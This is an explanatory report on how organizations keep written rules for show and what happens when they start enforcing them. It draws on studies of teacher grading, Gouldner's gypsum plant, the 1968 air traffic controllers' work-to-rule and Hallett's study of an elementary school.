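# Recoupling: what happens when organizations start enforcing rules they had kept for show

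## Rules that organizations keep but do not enforce

Many organizations keep written rules that their staff do not normally apply. For example, the safety manual sits on a shelf, or managers give nearly everyone the same grade on the annual appraisal form. Sociologists have tried since the 1970s to explain why such rules exist, and most of their explanations start outside the organization. Regulators, funders, insurers and courts expect to find the rule, and an organization that lacks it looks careless. A *ceremonial rule* is a written rule that an organization keeps mainly for this reason and does not normally apply to the work. *Policy-practice decoupling* is the gap between the written policy and what people do.

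Sometimes a new manager or a regulator starts to enforce a rule that an organization had kept for show. *Recoupling* is the process by which rule and practice then become tightly linked. Its effects depend a good deal on how the organization had benefited from not enforcing the rule.

### Loose coupling in schools

The vocabulary of coupling comes largely from the study of schools. The organizational theorist Karl Weick opened a 1976 essay with a strange soccer match, an image he owed to fellow theorist James March. The field is round and sloped, the goals are placed more or less at random, people come and go, add balls and claim goals as they please, and everyone plays as though it all made sense. Labaree (2023), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, quotes the passage along with Weick's suggestion that the referees are principals and the players students. Weick thought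 that the organization described in textbooks, which sets goals, picks the means by analysis and checks the results, was "rare in nature."

*Loose coupling* is a weak link between two parts of an organization, such as its rules and its daily work, so that one can change without much effect on the other. Under *tight coupling* the link is strong, and a change in the rules changes the work. In *Loose Coupling*, Weick (1988) looked back on his essay and explained that he chose "loose" to convey the parts' autonomy and "coupling" to convey their dependence on one another. He thought that an organization could be both loose and tight all the time, whereas theorists tended to sort organizations into one type or the other. He admitted that people liked his idea but didn't know how to study it.

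Hardly anyone inspects teaching in schools, and the few inspections are brief and perfunctory. But schools closely control who may teach and which students are in each class. Weick saw a trade-off between the two, since an organization that cannot check the work has more reason to check the worker's certificate.

He also saw advantages in the looseness. Teachers can adapt to their own classes, a failure in one classroom stays there, and schools avoid spending the time that close coordination takes. The drawback is that good ideas also spread poorly. Labaree counts six levels in American schooling, from the federal government down to the student, each partly insulated from the one above. He sees the later push for curriculum standards and high-stakes tests as an aggressive attempt to tighten the links between them.

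Ingersoll (1993) objected to treating schools as the model case, arguing that how loose a school looks depends on where one looks, by what criteria and how. A school may seem loosely controlled to someone who counts classroom inspections but tightly controlled to someone who follows timetables, registers and certificates. It is therefore safer to use the term for the link between one rule and one practice than for a whole organization.

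### Meyer and Rowan's argument

*Notes on the Structure of Educational Organizations* (1975), a conference paper, presents the stability of schools as a puzzle, because schools have few controls over instruction, their central activity, and no teaching method that everyone accepts as effective.

Most later work starts from the answer Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They opposed the theory that formal structure (departments, job titles, policies, procedures) spreads because it coordinates complicated work efficiently. Field research kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to govern the work, its spread needs some other explanation.

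Their explanation is the *institutional myth*, a widely shared idea of how a proper organization works. Organizations adopt these myths for the legitimacy they bring, whether or not they help the work. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* (Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer, 2019) describes them as idealized accounts of how organizations ought to run. The word "myth" does not imply that they are false. Examples include accountability and the belief that a serious company has a personnel department.

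Meyer and Rowan give the example of No Smoking signs. A building's owner needs them "regardless of their enforcement" because without them he faces charges of negligence and, at the extreme, the state may shut the building. Economic forecasts can also be useful even if nobody in the firm reads or believes them. They reassure investors, and when a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they planned rationally.

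Keeping rules for show leads outsiders to accept an organization as legitimate and give it money, which makes its survival depend less on results. Meyer and Rowan point out that a high school graduate is harder to discredit than a car, which customers can inspect and governments can discredit.

The trouble starts when the adopted rules meet the work, and it comes in two forms:

- **The rules clash with the work.** They are general and cases are particular. A mandated curriculum may not suit the students in the room, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Some structures are also pure cost from the standpoint of efficiency, like the bus route that the company must run whether or not anyone rides it.
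- **The rules clash with one another.** They come from different quarters, and an organization in search of support takes them all on. Ask who decides what a school teaches, and everyone from the government down to the individual teacher may claim to.

Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization can respond when the rules it is expected to follow do not fit its work, and they find a problem with each. It can refuse the rules, but then it loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient. It can follow them rigidly and cut itself off from the outside, but staff and clients lose patience when things do not work. It can cynically admit that the rules do not fit, but that destroys the legitimacy they brought. It can promise reform, but that concedes that its present structure is no good.

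Organizations keep the rules but separate them from the work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not interfere. Goals become vague and data on results disappear from view, so hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients." Staff settle practical problems informally because the formal rules, "if applied, would generate inconsistencies." The ability to get along with people and to coordinate in breach of the rules becomes valuable.

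The separation between rules and practice lasts because people assume that everyone is doing the job properly, an assumption Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Inspection threatens this assumption because it publicly questions people's competence and honesty, and may uncover things that nobody can then ignore. Organizations therefore keep inspection rare and ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments help them by mostly taking credentials and categories at face value, since this is more stable than checking.

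The 1977 article makes an argument and offers hypotheses but presents no data. Later research has documented the spread of expected structures well, but has tested less thoroughly whether those structures are disconnected from the work. Alvesson and colleagues note that many large quantitative studies measured only whether organizations had adopted the expected structure, not whether it affected the work. Finding out whether it did requires studies inside organizations.

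### An example: grading teachers

Teacher evaluation in the United States is one example. In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit, reported that most of the districts it studied rated fewer than 1 percent of teachers Unsatisfactory, although 81 percent of administrators could identify an ineffective teacher in their own school. Federal grants and waivers then gave states strong reasons to adopt stricter systems with several grades, and almost every state did. *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) covers results from 24 states, of which only Maryland and New Mexico had put more than 1 percent of their teachers in the lowest grade.

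Kraft and Gilmour then studied a large urban school district in the Northeast that had introduced a four-grade scale for evaluating teachers in 2012. A teacher graded below Proficient is put on an improvement plan, and another low grade during the plan triggers dismissal proceedings. Kraft and Gilmour asked the evaluators, who were principals and members of their administrative teams, what share of their teachers were performing below Proficient and what share they expected to grade that way. They compared both answers with the grades the evaluators gave.

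| School year | Judged below Proficient | Expected to grade below Proficient | Graded below Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 27.1% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| 2014/15 | 19.1% | 13.0% | 6.3% |

In the first year, roughly three in four of the teachers whom evaluators thought below standard were rated Proficient or better. Surprisingly, the evaluators' predictions (middle column) accounted for only about 3.5 points of the 20.5-point gap between the share of teachers they thought below standard and the share they rated that way. Two years later, their predictions accounted for about half of the gap. Evaluators had largely meant to apply the scale, and discovered the drawbacks of doing so once they began.

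In interviews with 24 principals, 14 cited time as a reason for not giving teachers low grades. Each low grade requires detailed written plans and repeated observations, so one elementary principal gave low grades only to the two or three teachers who most needed help and passed others he might have marked down. Some principals gave new teachers the benefit of the doubt. Others feared that a low grade would bring in the union and make the teacher stop listening to advice. One principal had forced out a bad math teacher and received a worse replacement.

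The district's scale was useful even though it did not determine the grades. Federal programs rewarded the state for adopting such a system. Leaving the lower grades mostly unused let principals decide which teachers to press and which to be patient with, and it prevented a good deal of conflict in their schools. Evaluators' estimates are not a true measure of teaching, however, and this is a single district. Some states are also less lenient. New Mexico graded 28.7 percent of its teachers below Proficient, compared with 1 percent or fewer in Hawaii, and Kraft and Gilmour doubt that the quality of teaching alone could explain the difference.

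### Rival explanations of the gap

The principals mostly said they were protecting the work, which is also how Meyer and Rowan explain the gap between rules and practice. If this explanation is right, the gap should be widest where a general rule fits the cases badly, and staff should readily apply the same rule where it fits. Outsiders should also have a fair idea of what is happening and choose not to intervene.

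A harsher explanation is that leaders are protecting their own interests. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) summarizes research by James Westphal and Edward Zajac that treats decoupling as calculated deception, in which firms mislead outsiders about their plans when powerful chief executives stand to lose from carrying out a policy. If so, the gap between policy and practice should be wider where executives have more power and more money at stake. It should shrink when the executive with the most to lose leaves, or when outsiders can see clearly what the firm is doing.

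People may also leave a rule unapplied because they think it is wrong. Mainhagu (2024), in *Les découplages comme des régulations disjointes*, reviews several studies of such cases, including one in which engineers and product managers delayed their company's plan to cut the energy consumption of its products, citing reliability and competitiveness. A sign of this kind of resistance is that practice changes when the people are replaced, while outside pressure stays the same.

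All three explanations assume that somebody chose the gap. Crilly and colleagues doubted that this is always so. They studied 17 multinationals in seven sectors, grouping similar firms in pairs and triads. Each group had at least one firm that had put its social responsibility policy into practice and one that had mostly just announced it. They held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. They scored each firm on conditions such as how much its managers agreed, and looked for combinations that were associated with a gap.

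Crilly and colleagues found two ways a gap between rules and practice arises, both in firms whose units responded locally, without coordination across the firm. In "faking it," managers knew much more than outsiders about what the firm was doing. The gap was intentional, and whether it appeared depended on how the managers saw their interests. In "muddling through," outsiders wanted incompatible things, and the gap emerged unplanned as units found their own answers. It depended on how far managers agreed in their reading of the situation. An executive at a chemicals company told the researchers, "we can't manage everything from the center."

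The study is good evidence that firms under the same pressure end up with gaps for different reasons. It is weaker evidence about how the work is done, because all 169 company interviews were with executives, only 41 of whom worked outside headquarters. A test of muddling through would compare units of the same firm. The practice should differ between units, and nobody should be able to trace the differences to a decision.

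The last explanation is ignorance. Mainhagu builds on the French sociologist Jean-Daniel Reynaud, for whom every group in a workplace makes its own rules. Mainhagu classifies gaps between official rules and practice by what happens between managers and workers. Managers may know of the workers' rules and avoid a confrontation, or they may try to impose the official rule and fail. They may also not know that the workers' rules exist, and the workers may not know the official one. Mainhagu's article is theoretical, so it shows that ignorance is a separate possibility but not how common it is.

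*Lost in Translation* (Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, August 2026) traces safety and health priorities through four large Greenlandic companies whose top managers called the work environment a high priority. The researchers found policy-practice decoupling at the top of the companies and, lower down, means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a policy that does not achieve its goal.

Interviews alone will rarely separate these explanations. A manager who kept a rule for show has reason to claim confusion, and one who muddled through can find a good reason afterwards. No principal told Kraft and Gilmour that they had passed a teacher to avoid an awkward conversation, though more than one said that people do avoid them. Better evidence would record what managers knew and intended beforehand, as the survey of evaluators did, and compare it with direct observation of the work. Researchers could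 also tell managers what their staff do. If the managers were ignorant rather than pretending, they should be surprised, and either the rule or the practice should change.

### Deception or defense

People who agree on why a gap between policy and practice exists can still disagree about whether it is wrong. The argument against it is that outsiders rely on a policy as a promise. Crilly and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the charity Christian Aid on British American Tobacco, which had formal health and safety policies while laborers in Brazil and Kenya lacked protective clothing. Outsiders could not easily see these conditions, and the gap harmed the people the policies were meant to protect.

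Meyer and Rowan had a different sort of case in mind, and they call the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent." They argue that people who commit to the official picture also commit to making things work behind it, and that this may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts when outside demands do not fit the job. A teacher who quietly departs from an unsuitable curriculum arguably does more for her students than one who follows it. Still, Meyer and Rowan decline to say whether loosely coupled organizations serve society well overall. Such organizations may shelter ineffective work, or they may produce better results in the long run.

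Whether an unenforced rule is defensible depends largely on who knows that it is not enforced. Meyer and Rowan stress that outsiders cooperate by not looking, and where that is true it is hard to call the gap between rule and practice deception. Yet they also hold that an organization that openly admitted the gap would wreck its own legitimacy. If everyone who mattered already knew and agreed, the admission would do very little harm. More likely, some outsiders, such as the accrediting agency, have a fair idea of the gap, while others, such as parents or consumers, have none. The defense of leaving a rule unenforced is strong when the people it protects know that nobody applies it and are better off for that, but it fails when they do not know and are worse off.

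The case of the graded teachers falls somewhere between. Three of the principals worried that low grades would go disproportionately to teachers who were not white. Lenient grading may have protected good teachers from biased judgments, or it may have left students with bad teachers, and it let the district avoid finding out which.

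## What recoupling means

Recoupling tightens the link between a rule and the work it governs without changing the rule's wording. Suppose the school district Kraft and Gilmour studied had told its principals to give every teacher the grade they privately thought right, and had checked that they did. The four-grade scale and the rules on improvement plans and dismissal would have stayed the same, but many more teachers would have been rated below Proficient, and principals would have had to do the extra paperwork and perhaps begin some dismissals.

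Spelled out, the definition has four parts:

- The rule exists in writing before the change, and nobody amends it.
- Before the change, people mostly settle the cases it covers on other grounds.
- After the change they settle those cases by the rule, so that a different rule would produce different work.
- The new link lasts long enough to become the normal way of working.

Compliance alone does not show a tight link between a rule and behavior. If a factory bans smoking in a workshop where nobody smokes, everyone complies, but management could drop the ban without changing what anyone does. The informative cases are those where the rule conflicts with what people would otherwise do. In the school district, these cases involved teachers whom a principal thought weak but preferred to be patient with.

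Recoupling also doesn't change the written rule, so a researcher who only counts policies will miss it, even if half the organizations in the sample are going through it. Theorists differ on how loosely they expect rules and practice to be connected to begin with, as Alvesson and colleagues point out. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations can adopt myths as a facade and work differently behind it. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell wrote instead about scripts and schemata, patterns so familiar that people cannot think of doing otherwise. Such people should follow the pattern in much of their daily work, leaving little gap between rule and practice. Recoupling can only happen where there is a gap to close, so the concept belongs with Meyer and Rowan's account.

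### Where the boundaries lie

When a hospital bans phones on its wards for the first time, staff can argue about whether the ban is a good idea. In a recoupling, the organization adopted the rule years ago, so that question is officially settled, and a manager can say that she is only asking people to do what they already agreed to. Staff who object have to defend a practice that appears nowhere on paper, which is awkward even when the practice is sensible.

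Recoupling and the ordinary implementation of a new rule both end with the rule governing the work, but recoupling also upsets arrangements people made while the rule went unenforced. If nobody has applied a rule for ten years, people have set staffing levels, promised delivery dates and perhaps taken the job because of that. A new rule followed from its first day gives people no time to make such arrangements.

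A crackdown is harder to distinguish from recoupling because the two look the same at first. Police who ticket every speeding driver for a week tighten the link between the speed limit and how people drive, but a week later it is loose again. There is no natural threshold for how long the link must stay tight to count as recoupling. A reasonable test is whether it stays tight after whatever prompted the change is gone, such as an inspector, a scandal or a zealous new manager.

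In selective enforcement, a manager who has ignored lateness for years might write up one employee who has just complained about her. The rule gives her grounds, but her opinion of the employee decides the case, and everyone else goes on arriving late. Enforcing a rule in only some cases isn't always selective in this sense. If a hospital starts to keep strict visiting hours in intensive care and nowhere else, the rule has recoupled in intensive care, and anyone can say in advance which visitors the staff will turn away.

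Organizations rarely change one thing at a time, so some cases fall on the border between recoupling and making a new rule. Often a manager leaves an old duty unchanged but attaches a penalty, a form or a deadline to it. The old duty has then recoupled, even though the manager used a new rule to do it. Guidance can recouple an old rule or create a new one. Suppose a manual requires "prompt" replies to complaints. If managers issue a memo requiring that replies actually be prompt from now on, they recouple the rule. If they also define "complaint" to include any critical remark on social media, they extend the rule to cases nobody thought it covered, which in practice makes it a new rule.

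An organization can also make rule and practice match by rewriting the manual to describe what people already do. It seems better not to call this recoupling, because the work stays the same and nobody loses an arrangement they relied on. Staff may also start filling in the forms as the rule requires while working as they always did. The rule is then tightly coupled to the records but only loosely coupled to the work.

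### Gouldner's gypsum plant

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described something close to this process more than two decades before Weick wrote about coupling. From 1948 to 1951 he led a team of researchers at a plant in the United States that mined gypsum and made it into wallboard. He called it the Oscar Center plant of the General Gypsum Company (all names in the study are fictitious). He set out to test Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy and came to think that bureaucracy takes more than one form. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), he distinguished three patterns by who enforces the rules and who obeys or resists them.

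| Type of rule | Who accepts it | Example at the plant | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | Neither managers nor workers | The no-smoking rule | Nobody enforces it and nobody obeys it |
| Representative | Both | The safety rules | Managers enforce it, largely by education, and workers obey |
| Punishment-centered | One side, which imposes it on the other | The rule against absenteeism | Managers discipline, and workers resist |

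The mock type is what this report calls a ceremonial rule. According to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of the book, such rules usually come from higher up and mean nothing to the people at the plant. Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, says people at the plant ignored the no-smoking rule except when the safety inspector came. Each visit was therefore a small crackdown, and because it ended when the inspector left, it helped keep the rule ceremonial. The inspector saw people following the rule, and the plant had no reason to give up smoking or drop the rule.

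Gouldner's types depend on how managers and workers regard a rule, so a rule can change type without anyone rewriting it. Recoupling turns a mock rule into one of the other two types. If managers and workers both come to see the point of the rule, it becomes representative, and there may be little trouble. If only one side wants it, it becomes punishment-centered.

Burawoy doubted that the representative outcome is often possible. Gouldner built each type on one or two rules and then extended it to a whole way of running a factory. Workers and managers can agree on safety rules because accidents harm both. They are much less likely to agree on what counts as a fair day's work, and a firm that has to compete may not be free to honor an agreement if they reach one. This is a fair objection to treating the types as options a company could choose from, but it matters less when they are used to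 classify individual rules.

#### What the new manager changed

The old manager, whom Gouldner calls Old Doug, ran the plant leniently. There were few rules, and managers rarely enforced them. Workers could move between jobs, and they did "government jobs," factory slang for private work on the employer's time or with its materials. Injured workers could recover in the sample room. Gouldner called this leniency the "indulgency pattern." It was a large part of what workers got in return for their cooperation and loyalty.

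Doug died in 1948. His successor, Vincent Peel, came with instructions from senior management to step up production. According to Burawoy, Peel introduced new rules, formalized discipline, abolished government jobs, supervised more closely, restricted moves between jobs and closed the sample room to the injured.

Only part of what happened at Oscar Center is recoupling. The closer supervision and formal discipline come closer to it than the other changes, because they brought consequences for ignoring rules the plant already had. The new rules don't count because they hadn't existed before, and closing the sample room looks more like withdrawing a favor than enforcing a rule. Burawoy does not list the no-smoking rule among Peel's targets, and it may well have stayed as it was. The case is still useful because it shows how much people had valued a lenient practice, which became clear only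 when they lost it.

Enforcement failed in the mine, where the miners resisted the rule against absenteeism. Gouldner put this down to their beliefs, their solidarity and the danger of their work, which made it seem legitimate to refuse close control. Burawoy thought Gouldner had neglected more material reasons. Mining is unpredictable and needs flexible crews, and the miners appear to have been on group piece rates, which encourage crews to run themselves. Danger alone doesn't protect anyone from discipline. Soldiers in combat work under close supervision, and South African mines used brutal coercion on Black workers who had few rights with which to resist it.

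Two years after the researchers arrived, the workers walked out in a wildcat strike, that is, one without the union's authorization. Peel had gone by then, and another new manager, Landman, had taken over. Gouldner found five sources of trouble:

- The company had moved an urgent export order to Oscar Center from another of its plants that was on strike.
- A traveling company engineer had behaved aggressively toward the chief steward.
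- Grievances and broken promises had piled up, and Landman's arrival brought them to a head.
- New board machines had made workers anxious, especially where they had to keep up the faster pace with old equipment.
- Foremen were doing production work themselves, which workers took as a form of close supervision.

Gouldner traced all five to the same cause. Management had replaced control through personal ties and trust with control through rules and punishment, and workers who had lost the indulgence lost their motivation to obey. They first held back effort and later went on strike. This explanation is plausible, but two of the five, a speed-up and an order moved from a striking plant, could start a strike even in a factory where managers had never enforced anything.

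#### Did the new manager cause it?

Gouldner's explanation centers on the succession. A newcomer has no personal ties to rely on and knows that head office will judge him by impersonal standards. Rules gave Peel a justification for his actions, some independence from his superiors and a way of checking on subordinates he didn't trust.

Burawoy noticed that the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years but that only the last change threatened the indulgency pattern, a detail Gouldner had passed over. Every one of those managers must have known that head office was watching, but conditions were different in 1948. The company had begun to install new machinery worth 1.5 million dollars shortly before Doug died, competition had grown after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Burawoy thought it quite conceivable that Doug would have done what Peel did if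 he had lived.

Gouldner partly answered this in *Wildcat Strike*, his second book on the plant. He argued that market pressure alone can't explain the choice, because management could also have responded by raising morale, for instance by setting machine speeds jointly with the workers. It preferred measures it could control. That explains why management chose rules over persuasion, but not when it did so. The six successions are the closest thing to a comparison within one plant, and they favor Burawoy's view. A new leader seems to have been an occasion for enforcement, but probably not enough by itself.

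### Hallett and Ventresca's rereading

Theorists following Meyer and Rowan treated coupling mostly as a condition that an organization is in. In *How Institutions Form* (2006), the sociologists Hallett and Ventresca returned to Gouldner's book, half a century after it appeared, to fill what they saw as a gap in institutional theory. They used the gypsum mine to argue that coupling is an activity. Someone has to tie the rule to the work, and others help or resist. Bureaucracy at the mine grew out of this activity, and it had to contend with an older order of authority in which workers and managers already had firm ideas about who could tell whom to do what.

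Hallett and Ventresca also read Gouldner's account as a conflict over what the rules meant, alongside the open and hidden struggles for power. A manager with head office behind him could see the attendance rule, for example, as an obvious requirement of efficient production. Miners who risked their lives underground saw it as control that nobody had a right to impose on them. The text of a rule does not settle such a dispute, so anyone who sets out to enforce it has to win the argument about its purpose as well as catch offenders. Hallett and Ventresca say that people "inhabit" institutions, meaning that institutions give people materials and guidelines for dealing with one another, and people supply the meaning and force.

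A study of recoupling therefore has to do more than measure the gap between rule and practice before and after. It also has to find out who tied the two together, what they said the rule was for and whose older arrangement it displaced. Hallett was by then studying the turmoil in a city school, where he could watch this happen himself. The gypsum paper, by contrast, has no new observations and depends on what Gouldner's team chose to write down. It is also open to Burawoy's complaint about Gouldner. A close account of the struggle inside the plant can explain how the rules took hold there, but not why the struggle began in 1948 rather than under an earlier manager.

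### Working to rule

Workers can also enforce rules on management, as Peel did on his workers. In a work-to-rule, workers in a dispute strictly follow time-consuming rules that nobody normally applies. Labor organizers like to tell the story of Austrian postal workers who had to weigh every item of mail but normally skipped letters that were plainly within the limit. During a dispute they carried every item to the scales and back, and by the second day the office was full of unweighed mail.

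The best documented American case is from aviation. In January 1968 discontented controllers around New York founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), which had well over 5,000 members across the country by the end of June. On July 3 its president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety." According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a post on the former controller Don Brown's blog, Get the Flick, Rock said that FAA supervisors were violating the standards for separation, the distance that controllers must keep between aircraft, to fit in all the traffic. From then on, PATCO's controllers would "go by the procedures in the manual." *Unfriendly skies*, a partisan labor history, blames the violations on staffing. According to this account, air traffic grew very quickly in the 1960s, but the government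 hired no controllers from 1964 to 1968, so each one handled more aircraft and broke the safety rules to prevent delays.

Sixteen days after Rock's announcement, 1,927 aircraft around New York were late taking off or landing, some by as much as three hours, and the jam spread to other cities. In its entry for that day, which Brown reproduces in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA mainly blamed a long-neglected system that could not handle the summer tourist traffic, and said PATCO's slowdown had made the problem worse. The agency had an interest in how people saw the slowdown, but its judgment is more believable because it was largely blaming its own system. The 1,927 delays therefore do not measure the effect of following the rules, since some of those aircraft would have been late anyway and the entry does not estimate how many.

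#### What it shows about unenforced rules

People usually take work-to-rule as proof that organizations depend on their employees' willingness to bend the rules. The postal workers are a good example, because weighing an obviously light letter achieves nothing, and the service depended on clerks who knew to skip it.

The separation standards were different because they existed to stop aircraft from colliding. If Rock was right, the airlines' schedules were possible only because controllers broke them. The rule was sensible, and applying it showed that the schedules assumed more capacity than the system could safely provide. A work-to-rule can show that output depends on people not applying a rule in full, but it can't show whether the rule should be relaxed or the output reduced.

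Starting in June 1969, the FAA capped flights under instrument rules at five busy airports between 6 a.m. and midnight. The hourly limits were 80 at Kennedy, 135 at O'Hare in Chicago, and 60 each at La Guardia, Newark and Washington National. The FAA meant the caps to last six months, but it extended most of them in 1970, noting that the percentage of delayed aircraft at the five airports had fallen substantially.

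A work-to-rule is a poor guide to how disruptive permanent enforcement would be. Workers who want delay will choose the slowest defensible reading of every rule. They also apply all the rules at once and without warning, whereas a manager who means to enforce a rule permanently can hire people or reduce the load first. EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* describes controllers in the New York slowdown as following all regulations precisely, which goes further than most recouplings do.

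#### Is it recoupling?

A work-to-rule meets most of the definition of recoupling, because the wording of the rules stays the same and work that had departed from them now follows them. But it doesn't meet the duration requirement, since the workers normally intend to stop once they get what they want. It is therefore a crackdown carried out by subordinates. Operation Air Safety came closer to recoupling than most work-to-rules do, because Rock announced that controllers would work this way from then on. If they had kept it up after the dispute, it would have been a recoupling started by subordinates.

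The controllers' later disputes show why working to rule appeals to people who may not strike. When 477 PATCO members called in sick in June 1969, the FAA suspended 80 of them. About 3,000 joined a longer sickout in the spring of 1970, and the agency suspended nearly 1,000 and fired 52, according to FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. It is much harder to discipline people for following the manual, but they can still be stopped. PATCO's members worked to rule again in spring 1978, and the union ended the slowdown in June to comply with a federal court injunction, according to AIReform's *This Day in FAA History*. The court had in effect ordered controllers to return to their usual, looser practice. Their employer could count on that practice whatever the manual required, and a concerted refusal to follow it was a job action.

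### What sets recoupling off

At Oscar Center a new manager, new machinery and a harder market arrived close together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The triggers in the table probably often combine in other cases too. Each trigger removes something that had kept the rule from being enforced, such as a tolerant boss or an outsider who preferred not to look.

| Trigger | How it works |
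|---|---|
| A new leader | The newcomer owes nobody the old leniency, and superiors judge him or her by results that the rules seem to secure. |
| Outside measurement | Someone beyond the organization begins to check what people do and to publish or reward the result, so a written policy no longer satisfies them. |
| A law | A court, regulator or injured party gains the power to hold the organization to its own wording. |
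| Staff turnover | The people who knew which rules to ignore leave, and their replacements learn the job from the manual. |
| Software | The system will not proceed until the user has completed the step that the rule requires, and no colleague is there to wave it through. |
| Members who take the rule seriously | Someone inside acts on the rule or asks for what it promises, and others find it hard to say openly that nobody meant it. |

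## The school where accountability rules began to be enforced

The best-known study of recoupling involves both a new leader and outside pressure. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years in an elementary school in a Midwestern city, where a new principal had begun to hold teachers to accountability policies that previously had little to do with their lessons. Hallett calls it Costen Elementary School in one of his book chapters. His main account, *The Myth Incarnate*, appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2010. As the title suggests, accountability had been an ideal that the school endorsed but kept at a distance, and now it was being put into practice.

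Hallett and the sociologist Amelia Hawbaker later defined accountability as the idea that schools should answer for their educational outcomes. In practice it means surveillance, rewards and punishments, often based on test scores. It works well as an institutional myth because few people would argue that schools should be accountable to no one.

### What the principal's checks changed

Before the change, accountability policy at Costen seems to have been only loosely linked to everyday work, much as Weick or Meyer and Rowan would have expected. A teacher in such a school can sincerely agree that schools should be accountable and still teach as she thinks best.

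The new principal's checks ended that. Hallett summarized the result in a 2016 article with Emily Meanwell, in a passage Carrigan quotes at length in *Inhabited institutionalism*. Teachers and administrators recoupled their everyday work to policy mandates, and as they dealt with one another, a policy that looked rational took on an irrational meaning, which the teachers called "turmoil." This is a strange outcome, because accountability is supposed to make a school more orderly by settling what people have to do and who answers for it. By this account, teachers as well as administrators did the recoupling, so teachers were changing how they worked while coming to see the change as a disaster.

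According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, teachers adjusting to the new principal often felt that the school was not adequately addressing their concerns. They believed that the official channels for complaint were closed to them and complained to one another instead, sometimes during formal meetings.

### How uncertainty turned into a dispute

The word "turmoil" covered both uncertainty and conflict, and the uncertainty came first. Teachers had relied on their routines to know what was expected and what counted as good work. Once the principal's checks broke those routines, they could no longer be sure of either.

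Enforcing a written rule can leave people less sure of what to do, because a rule that nobody has applied has no past cases to show what it means. Suppose a handbook requires teachers to follow the district's curriculum. If principals have always enforced this, a teacher knows whether she may spend an extra week on fractions, because she or a colleague has tried it. If they have only just started, she doesn't know, and the principal quite possibly hasn't decided. For a while, the teachers have lost the old standard and don't have a usable new one.

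Hallett and Hawbaker connect moments like this with the work of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who deliberately disrupted everyday situations to reveal the order people took for granted. Even a small disruption can badly damage such an order, so a principal who thinks she is adding one modest check may be removing something that much of the teachers' day depended on.

This kind of uncertainty can end quietly, as the principal explains what she wants, a few borderline cases come up, and people learn the new standard whether or not they like it. At Costen, however, the teachers built a shared account of what the school used to be like and what sort of person the principal was. The argument then became political, with people asking who had the right to decide how they taught as well as what the rule required of them. Spillane and Anderson (2019) describe school leaders and teachers similarly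 renegotiating, as policy shifted, what it means to be a professional educator and who, or what, has authority over teaching.

Hallett and Hawbaker draw here on Herbert Blumer, who held that people act toward things according to what those things mean to them, and that they work out these meanings with other people. Teachers could see a new check on classrooms as help, distrust or a bid for power. Those who discussed it in the corridor would tend to settle on one of these meanings, though not necessarily the one the principal intended. The teachers' account of the past didn't have to be accurate. They had good reason to remember the old arrangement fondly, and their dislike of the principal probably made it look better still.

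The order of events matters because a shared account affects how people interpret what happens next. Hallett and Meanwell, borrowing a phrase, write that earlier meanings "feed forward" into later encounters. A memo setting out exactly what the principal will look for in a lesson would help a teacher who is merely unsure, but a teacher who has already concluded that the principal wants control could read it as proof. If this is right, explanation works best early and may make things worse if a leader waits for open complaints before offering it.

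#### What the filmed meetings add

Hallett also filmed regular meetings where teachers, one from each grade, discussed problems and policies, according to John Tierney's *New York Times* article on the study, excerpted in Paul's Newsline's *Office Gossip* (2009). The footage shows teachers criticizing their principal behind her back.

Hallett defines gossip as informal talk in which people evaluate someone who isn't there. Researchers had mostly recorded it in informal settings. In *Gossip at Work*, Hallett, Harger and Eder (2009) compared their recordings with models built on that earlier data and identified eleven kinds of response that the models lacked. Four used indirectness, which hid a criticism under ambiguity, and seven used avoidance, which changed the direction of the talk.

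The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame sociologist examines human interaction to explain organizational dynamics* (January 2026) gives a mild example of how people deflect criticism of a colleague. Someone remarks that Tim Hallett was late to the meeting, and a colleague replies by mentioning how much Hallett loves teaching. Listeners can also challenge the criticism or change the subject.

These findings suggest that the teachers' account of the principal did not simply spread through the staff. A critic had to offer it, often in a form she could later deny, and her colleagues could take it up or steer away from it. Each time they took it up, it gained a little support. The teachers' indirectness may show that they didn't fully trust one another, but people are often guarded in official meetings, and these teachers knew they were being filmed. They probably spoke more freely elsewhere.

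### Where trust was lost

In Meyer and Rowan's view, inspection calls people's competence into question. On their account, the principal's checks withdrew her trust in the teachers, or at least could look that way to them. This could happen even if she thought highly of them, because the teachers could see the checks but had to guess at her opinion.

The teachers then lost trust in the principal, which made it harder for her to apply the rules well. A general rule will fit some classes badly, and the principal needs teachers to tell her which. Teachers who think the official channels are closed tell each other instead, and the principal may take their silence for agreement or hear only that people are talking about her. Either way, she doesn't learn what she needs to apply the rule sensibly, and it keeps causing trouble that she could have fixed.

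What happened among the teachers is less clear. Tierney describes two views of gossip, one that it enforces a group's rules and holds the group together, and the other that it is a hostile act by individuals. Both could easily be true in one school. Complaining about the principal would bring the teachers who agreed closer together, but a teacher who thought the principal had a point would have to argue, change the subject or keep quiet.

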